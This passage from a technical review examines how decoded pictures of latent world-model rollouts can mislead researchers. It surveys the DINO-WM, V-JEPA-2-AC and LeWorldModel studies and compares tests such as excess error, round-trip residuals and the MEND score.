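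Hegde and colleagues decoded rollouts of recorded actions, which resemble the training data, so the pictures also don't show how the model behaves during planning. When planners searched freely over actions, average success across the tasks fell to between 3 and 8 percent for every model tested. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the planners exploited errors in the predictions. Decoding the futures the planners chose would have been a better way to look for such errors.

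Terver and colleagues found a similar mismatch between decoded rollouts and planning quality in V-JEPA-2-AC, a robot world model that predicts the latents of the V-JEPA 2 video encoder. While retraining it, they discovered a bug in the original training code. In the second step of a training rollout, the bug taught the model to return its first prediction unchanged instead of using it to predict the next latent. After they fixed the bug, the retrained model's plans matched recorded robot actions much better than the public version's did, but decoded rollouts from the two were "very comparable".

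The public version also seemed to pass a test with a cup. From the same starting frame, the robot either closes or opens its gripper and moves up, and the cup should rise only if the gripper closes. A model can evidently predict this difference correctly and still plan poorly.

The similar pictures have at least two possible explanations. The two versions may predict almost equally well for the actions in the decoded rollouts, but not for the many candidates that a planner compares. Or their latents may differ even in these rollouts, in ways that the decoder doesn't show. Measuring the drift of both versions on the decoded rollouts would help to distinguish these explanations. Similar drift would favour the first, while a clear difference would suggest the second.

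Terver and colleagues were cautious about their decoders, which they call "a probing tool". They decoded each frame separately so the decoder couldn't make a rollout look more consistent over time than the latents were. They contrast this approach with Cosmos, a video world model whose powerful diffusion decoder can produce attractive pictures even when the predictions are less accurate. Zhou and colleagues likewise treat DINO-WM's decoder as optional, though they use its pictures to score predictions.

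However, decoding frames separately doesn't make pictures from different models comparable. Terver and colleagues used the cup test to argue that their model predicts the effects of actions better than DINO-WM and V-JEPA-2-AC. These models use different encoders, each with its own decoder, so part of the visible difference may come from the decoders. A re-encoded row for each model would have shown how well its decoder draws a gripper and a cup from ordinary latents.

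In a simulated bin-picking task, DINO-WM's decoded rollouts seem to have been less accurate for actions chosen by the planner than for recorded actions. The decoded plan showed the arm picking up the object, but when the researchers ran half of the plan in the simulator, the arm reached the target location without the object. Decoded rollouts of recorded actions, lasting 90 simulator steps, appeared to capture the object's motion well.

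Terver and colleagues conclude that the gripper's actions need a separate optimisation procedure. That might help the search avoid the bad plans, but the predictor would still predict a successful grasp for the same faulty actions. The decoded picture may have been faithful to the model's prediction. If the model predicted that the object would move, the picture correctly showed why the planner chose a plan that would fail.

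Bansal and colleagues decoded the final predicted latent after each revision of a plan and saw it move towards the goal. In a TwoRooms example, the predicted distance fell from 1.30 to 0.19 over three revisions. In a Push-T example, it fell from 0.122 to 0.031 after the first revision and barely changed after that. They conclude that the revisions do "real work". The revisions improve the predicted outcome, but so would a search that found a false grasp. Running the first draft and the final plan in the simulator would show whether the real outcome also improved.

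In another case, the robot's behaviour gives some support to the decoded picture. Terver and colleagues trained a model on recordings of real robots and tested it in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen. In every episode, the decoded arm was to the left of its true position. An error in the decoder alone would not affect the planner. But the robot often failed to pick up objects, which requires a precise estimate of the arm's position, so the latents were probably wrong too. If they were, most missed grasps should be to the right of the object, because a planner that brings the imagined arm to the object will leave the real arm too far to the right.

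### From one rollout to a failure rate

A single rollout is enough to disprove a general rule. The compressed DINO-WM sequence shows that a more coherent picture doesn't always mean a more accurate forecast, and the bin-picking plan shows that a convincing picture of success can precede a failure. We can't tell from these two cases how often either problem occurs.

Even when rollouts are chosen at random, a few are not enough to estimate the failure rate precisely. If half of all rollouts failed, four chosen at random would still all match the real outcome about 6 percent of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need 59 accurate rollouts in a row. Similarly, if they decode only one randomly chosen rollout and it fails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent.

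These calculations don't apply if researchers chose an example because it looked interesting. A striking failure might be one of three rollouts they viewed or one of three thousand. Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing their TwoRooms trials before looking at any pictures. They took the first four trials in which the start and the goal were at least 16 pixels apart.

Li and colleagues did something similar for a figure on another question. They compared two compressed versions of C-JEPA on 200 sets of candidate plans, using the original model's costs to judge the choices. In 16 sets (8 percent), the version with the lower prediction error chose a worse plan. The figure shows the set with the median deterioration, so readers know the example is typical of those 16. Li and colleagues give no comparable count for the decoded T.

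## Tests of whether a render can be trusted

To find out how often decoded rollouts mislead people, researchers need tests they can run on thousands of rollouts without judging each picture by eye. Some tests compare a prediction with what happened, so they work only on recordings or in a simulator. Others need only the predicted latent and trained networks, so a planner could run them on futures that never take place.

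### Errors through a frozen decoder

The excess error that Cheung and He report is one of three quantities in a protocol they applied to LeWorldModel. At each step of a recording, their frozen state decoder D receives the encoded latent of the next real frame and, separately, the latent that the predictor computed for that moment. With s for the true state, the errors are

E_repr = d(D(enc(oₜ₊₁)), sₜ₊₁)

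E_pred = d(D(pred(zₜ, aₜ)), sₜ₊₁)

E_excess = E_pred − E_repr

The function d squares the error in each physical quantity, divides it by that quantity's variance in the training data, and averages the results, so always guessing the average state would give an error of about 1. The protocol also works for pictures if D is a picture decoder trained only on encoded latents and the true frame replaces s. E_repr is then the error that a re-encoding control measures.

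The three tasks that Cheung and He tested gave very different results.

| Task | E_repr | E_pred | Share of E_pred added by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 22% |
| TwoRooms | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 99.7% |
| Robot arm and cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.3% |

The cube predictor's E_pred is about 24 times the TwoRooms predictor's, but D makes nearly all of that error on encoded latents too. Cheung and He nevertheless conclude that the cube predictor does worse than assuming constant velocity, because its skill score against that assumption was −0.74. If skill has its usual definition, 1 minus the predictor's error divided by the constant-velocity error, then the constant-velocity error was about 0.141. The constant-velocity guess used true states and never passed through D. Since D's error on encoded latents was 0.244, even a perfect predictor would have had a skill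 of −0.73.

A perfect predictor has zero excess error because the predicted latent D receives is identical to the encoded one, but zero excess error doesn't prove that a predictor is perfect. D may ignore the part of the latent that is wrong. For example, a decoder that always returned the average state would give every predictor zero excess error. A decoder trained on rollouts could also remove the excess error by learning to correct the predictor's mistakes, so D has to train only on encoded latents.

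### Why averages are safer than single frames

Average excess error correlated with average drift across fifteen Push-T checkpoints (0.85), but the two were almost uncorrelated for individual predictions (0.012). The checkpoints came from three runs of extra training on the released model, five from each run.

A little algebra suggests why single frames are so much less reliable. Suppose the state is one number. Let r be D's error on the encoded latent, and let p be the change in D's output when it receives the predicted latent instead. Then

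excess error = (r + p)² − r² = p² + 2rp

If r and p are unrelated, the term 2rp averages out to about zero over many predictions, but it can be large in any one of them. The Push-T averages correspond to a typical r of 0.051 and a typical p of 0.027, so 2rp is about 0.0028 in size, nearly four times the average excess error of 0.00074. In many single frames, the excess error would be negative. In TwoRooms, where r is tiny, 2rp is only about a ninth of the average excess error, and the correlation for individual predictions was much higher, at 0.34 to 0.59. On the cube task, where r dominates, the correlation was −0.007.

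Cheung and He suggest instead that TwoRooms differs because its state has only two dimensions, so errors in position dominate the drift. Both explanations could be right. Researchers could distinguish between them by measuring p directly, as the distance between D's outputs for the predicted and encoded latents. If p correlated strongly with drift in single frames, the poor correlation would mostly reflect D's ordinary error rather than errors caused by unfamiliar latents.

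Low error in this protocol also doesn't guarantee good plans. Between the first and fifth checkpoints of the extra training, E_pred fell by a further 11 percent, but planning success hardly changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints, the correlation between E_pred and planning success was −0.010, though the planning tests could not detect changes smaller than about 4 percentage points.

The protocol covers a single predicted step from a real frame, while most decoded pictures come from longer rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied frozen state probes to free-running rollouts, which is close to a multi-step version of E_pred. They also tested how deliberately damaging a model affected different measures. They used the true cart-pole simulator as the world model and added noise to its transitions. Probes on encoded latents stayed perfect while reward fell, so a low E_repr is no evidence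 that the predictor works. When they kept the transitions exact and corrupted the encoder instead, the predicted latents stopped matching the encoded ones, but reward could stay high. A large drift can therefore be a false alarm if all that matters is whether the agent succeeds.

### Encoding the picture again

A different test needs no true future. It encodes the render and compares the result with the latent that produced it:

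residual = ‖ẑ − enc(dec(ẑ))‖

If the decoder leaves something out of the picture, the encoder can't recover it, so the latent encoded from the picture will usually differ from the original. This happens with the block whose position the latent stores twice. The decoder draws the edited latent (120, 100) as a block at 120, and encoding that picture gives (120, 120). The residual is 20, so the researcher knows that the picture doesn't match the whole latent before running the predictor.

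Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used a related check on decoders for image encoders. They encoded each generated picture and ranked a validation set of 50,000 images by how close their latents were to the picture's latent. With the Dino encoder, the image that supplied the original latent had an average rank of 1.00, so it was practically always the closest. The original latents all came from real images, so the result doesn't cover imagined latents. Ranking is also more lenient than a residual, because a picture passes if the source image ranks first, even if their latents are far apart.

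The decoder was a diffusion model, which can draw many different pictures from the same latent. Details that stay the same across the pictures are in the latent, and the decoder filled in the rest. If the world model had discarded the colour of the floor, the decoder should draw floors in several colours.

### The residual in a large world model

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested the residual on imagined latents. They trained a 350-million-parameter model based on Dreamer 4. Their dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, ten of which they kept out of the original training. They trained the encoder and decoder first, then froze them. The predictor starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce a latent for the next frame.

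They use the word hallucination for output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and distinguish three kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example or test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The encoder and decoder misrepresent a real frame, before any prediction | An unfamiliar maze comes back with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data |
| Action-marginalised | The prediction barely depends on the action | Shuffling the actions between examples raises the prediction error by less than 10 percent |
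| Scene-diverging | The rollout contains physically impossible events | In Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point |

The maze shows that a wrong picture can look undamaged. On ten tasks from the training data, reconstructed frames scored 38.29 dB. On the ten unseen tasks they scored 17.34 dB, a squared error about 120 times as large. Fine-tuning on the unseen tasks raised the score to 38.04 dB. Wan 2.1, a publicly available encoder and decoder trained on much broader video, scored 36.62 dB on these tasks without fine-tuning, so the original problem was probably a lack of varied training scenes. Comparing the current camera frame with its reconstruction can reveal this fault without waiting for the future.

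For predicted latents, Hansen and Wang used the residual and two signals from the predictor. Flow instability measures how much the predictor's estimate of the final latent changes in the later noise-removal steps. Inter-seed variance measures how much the predictions differ when the predictor starts from different random noise. They divided all three signals by the scene's typical motion, because fast scenes raise them even when the model predicts well. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality.

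### How much of the correlation is scene motion?

Part of this correlation may come from how Hansen and Wang measured the signal and rollout quality. They defined rollout quality as the model's gain in PSNR over repeating the last frame. Suppose two tasks both have a raw residual of 1, but motion is 0.2 in one and 2 in the other. Dividing the residual by motion gives a signal of 5 for the slow task and 0.5 for the fast one. Repeating the last frame is also nearly perfect in the slow task, so the model can gain little over it. The slow task would therefore have a high signal and a low quality score even if the model predicted both tasks equally well.

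Their own comparison suggests that this matters. They used AUC to measure how well each signal identified tasks in which the model ignored actions, and tasks in which it did no better than repeating the last frame.

| Signal | Ignores actions | No better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
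| Inter-seed variance, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

For failed rollouts, scene motion alone did slightly better than the residual and almost as well as the other two signals. The residual did add something for ignored actions. Since Hansen and Wang used one motion value per task, comparing rollouts within each task would remove the effect of that division and show more clearly what the residual contributes.

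In another, more encouraging experiment, they let an agent look for situations with a high residual and collect 50 recordings of each unseen task. After fine-tuning on these, the planner scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.228 after fine-tuning on random actions and 0.362 after fine-tuning on recordings of people playing. This suggests that a high residual helps locate gaps in the training data, although each task had only three test episodes.

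However, a high residual doesn't show which part of the model is faulty. On the unseen tasks, the residual divided by motion started at 3.86. It was 4.17 after fine-tuning only the predictor on recordings of random actions, and 1.20 after fine-tuning the encoder and decoder as well. Most of the residual therefore came from the encoder and decoder, even though the test was applied to latents from the predictor. Reporting the residual for encoded latents of recent real frames as well would help, because if it is just as high, the predicted latent may not be unusual.

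### When a low residual means little

A latent that encodes the wrong state can have a residual of zero. If the predictor puts the block in the wrong place but the latent is otherwise ordinary, the decoder draws the block there and the encoder recovers the same latent. The unfamiliar maze could also pass if the encoder gave it exactly the latent of a familiar one, because decoding and re-encoding would return that latent unchanged. The high residuals on unseen tasks suggest that the match was usually incomplete, but the closest matches would be the hardest to detect.

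An off-distribution latent can have a low residual too. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) studied the reverse round trip, from picture to latent and back, which engineers use to detect unusual pictures. They proved that a linear encoder and decoder can perfectly reproduce pictures arbitrarily far from the training data. By the same algebra, if a trained linear pair has no spare dimensions, encoding exactly reverses decoding, so every latent comes back unchanged and has a residual of zero, even one that places the block ten table widths away.

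Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in a nonlinear network trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. One latent far from the training data decoded to a shape that was none of these digits. Yet when the network encoded this shape and decoded it again, the error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. The failure appeared with only some choices of digits and random seeds, so a few successful checks would not rule it out. Bouman and Heskes measured the error between pictures, and the residual between latents could in principle have been larger.

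*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) likewise warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. In *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026) tried to predict which plans made with LeWorldModel would fail from how poorly a small dictionary of typical patterns could rebuild the model's internal signals. On ordinary Push-T goals, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the planner's own cost. Their method had no picture decoder, so this is only indirect evidence of how the residual would perform.

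The model's design can also limit the test. In DreamerV3, encoding a render gives a new random part z but no new memory h, so the test could miss an error in h.

### A network that points towards reachable states

Alrasheed and colleagues designed their method, MEND, to estimate how far a predicted latent is from any that could really follow the current one. They train a separate network s, called a score network, on pairs of consecutive encoded latents. The training program adds noise to the second latent in each pair, and the network learns to point back towards latents that could plausibly follow the first. For random noise ε and noise level σ, the loss is

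σ²‖s(zₜ₊₁ + σε | zₜ, σ) + ε/σ‖²

For a single example, the ideal output is −ε/σ, which points from the noisy latent to the real one. The network doesn't receive ε, so it learns the average of the ideal outputs for each noisy latent. This average is the score, the direction in which the probability of the next latent rises fastest. When σ is small, a latent at distance r from the reachable ones has a score of length r/σ², pointing at the nearest of them. For example, with σ = 0.1 the latent (1.89, 0) from the pinned-block example is 0.89 outside the circle and has a score of length 89. Moving the latent by σ² times its score, a distance of 0.89, takes it to (1, 0).

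MEND flags a prediction when its score vector is unusually long. Alrasheed and colleagues tested it on DINO-WM in two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. The score network never trained on the model's predictions or on examples of errors, and running it takes about half the computation of one predictor step.

| Result | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Detection AUC of a simple Gaussian model | 0.65 | 0.63 |
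| Localisation (chance is 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Reduction in latent error after one correction | 6.4% | 3.0% |

Alrasheed and colleagues labelled a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median, so half of the predictions were wrong by definition. The detection AUC therefore measures how well the score separates larger errors from smaller ones, not how often the pictures would have misled anyone.

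The score may be more useful to a viewer for locating errors than for detecting them. It has a separate part for each of DINO-WM's image patches, and the largest parts mark the patches most likely to be wrong. It located errors better in PointMaze, where detection was weaker, probably because most of the error there is in the few patches around the agent. It also located them about as well late in a rollout as at the start, even though the total error had more than doubled. Researchers could shade these patches in the render so that viewers wouldn't trust a sharply drawn agent in a shaded patch as much as the walls around it.

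### What the score can't correct

The corrections moved each latent along its score and improved almost every prediction, but only slightly. When Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the correction at every step of a rollout in Wall, it reduced the error by about 8 percent at the first step and 3.5 percent at the ninth. As they acknowledge, the method can't undo errors along the set of valid states. On the pinned block's circle, for example, a correction would move (0.9, 1.2) to (0.6, 0.8) and leave the block turned by 53 degrees. An inaccurate score network would also produce modest corrections, so we can't tell from the small gains how much of the error lies along the set.

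Because the score depends on the current latent, it can reveal some errors that leave no residual. Suppose the block starts at 0 degrees and can turn at most 10 degrees in a step. A prediction of 53 degrees is an ordinary latent with a residual of zero, but it lies 0.73 from the nearest reachable latent, so its score should be high. Slow errors are harder to detect. If a rollout turns the block 5 degrees too far at every step, the block is 50 degrees off after ten steps. But if the network scores each latent against the imagined one before it, every step looks possible and no single score is unusual.

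The score also doesn't account for which action the agent took, so it can't flag a state that would have been reachable only with a different action. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to fix this with a network that infers the action from two consecutive latents, so that it can be compared with the real one. This check had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. They think wrong predictions usually still fit the action because the predictor receives the action as an input. Swapping the actions at least shows whether a predictor uses them. When Cheung and He replaced the true action with one from another recording, E_pred rose to 29 times its normal value on Push-T but only to 2.1 times on the cube task, where D's own error probably hid much of the effect.

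### Two wrong predictions, one correct picture

The two-pixel linear decoder shows how much the tests' results can differ. This example uses the version with w = 0 and lets t range from −10 to 10 in arbitrary brightness units. The decoder turns (z₁, z₂) into the picture (z₁, −z₁), and the encoder turns a picture (p, q) into the latent ((p − q)/2, 0). The scene is at rest with a true latent of (3, 0), and t can change by at most 1 per step.

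| | Prediction (3, 4) | Prediction (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture (the true one is (3, −3)) | (3, −3) | (5, −5) |
| Drift | 4 | 2 |
| Excess error in t | 0 | 4 |
| Round-trip residual | 4 | 0 |
| Distance from the nearest reachable latent | 4 | 1 |

The prediction (3, 4) gives exactly the right picture, so its excess error is zero. But encoding that picture gives (3, 0), leaving a residual of 4 for the part of the latent that the picture doesn't show. A correction along the score would return this latent to (3, 0). The prediction (5, 0) gives a clean picture of the wrong state. Its residual is zero because the encoder recovers the same latent from the picture, but its excess error is 4. A correction would move it only to (4, 0), the nearest state that the scene could have reached.

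With b = 0.5 and c = 0, the earlier linear predictor turns the error in (3, 4) into the error in (5, 0) in one step. The residual is 4 while the picture is still correct and falls to zero just as the picture becomes wrong. Testing only the last frame of the rollout would miss this warning, so it is better to compute the residual at every step. Like the residual, ensemble disagreement can be computed without the true future, but it may also fall as a rollout returns to familiar latents.

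The decoder can change these results. With w = (0.2, −0.2), the prediction (3, 4) gives the picture (3.8, −3.8), which looks like an ordinary picture of another state. The excess error rises from 0 to 0.64, although the predicted state coordinate is still correct. Someone using the frozen-decoder protocol would attribute the error in z₁ to the predictor, when the decoder introduced it. The residual is about 4.1, which is at least a sign that the latent and its picture don't match.

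### Which tests respond to which faults

"Yes" in the table means that a test should normally respond to the fault if the encoder is accurate and, for MEND, the score network is too. The last row shows which tests need the true future.

| Fault | Re-encoding control | Drift | Excess error | Round-trip residual | MEND score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder or decoder misrepresents real frames | Yes | No | No, it appears in E_repr | Often | No |
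| The latent is off-distribution but the picture is correct | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The latent is off-distribution and the decoder draws the wrong state | No | Yes | Yes, but it blames the predictor | Usually | Yes |
| The latent is ordinary but the state is out of reach in one step | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The latent is ordinary and the state is reachable but wrong | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
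| A decoder trained on rollouts hides the predictor's error | No | Yes | Only with a separate frozen decoder | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Does the test need the true future? | Only to check future frames | Yes | Yes | No | No |
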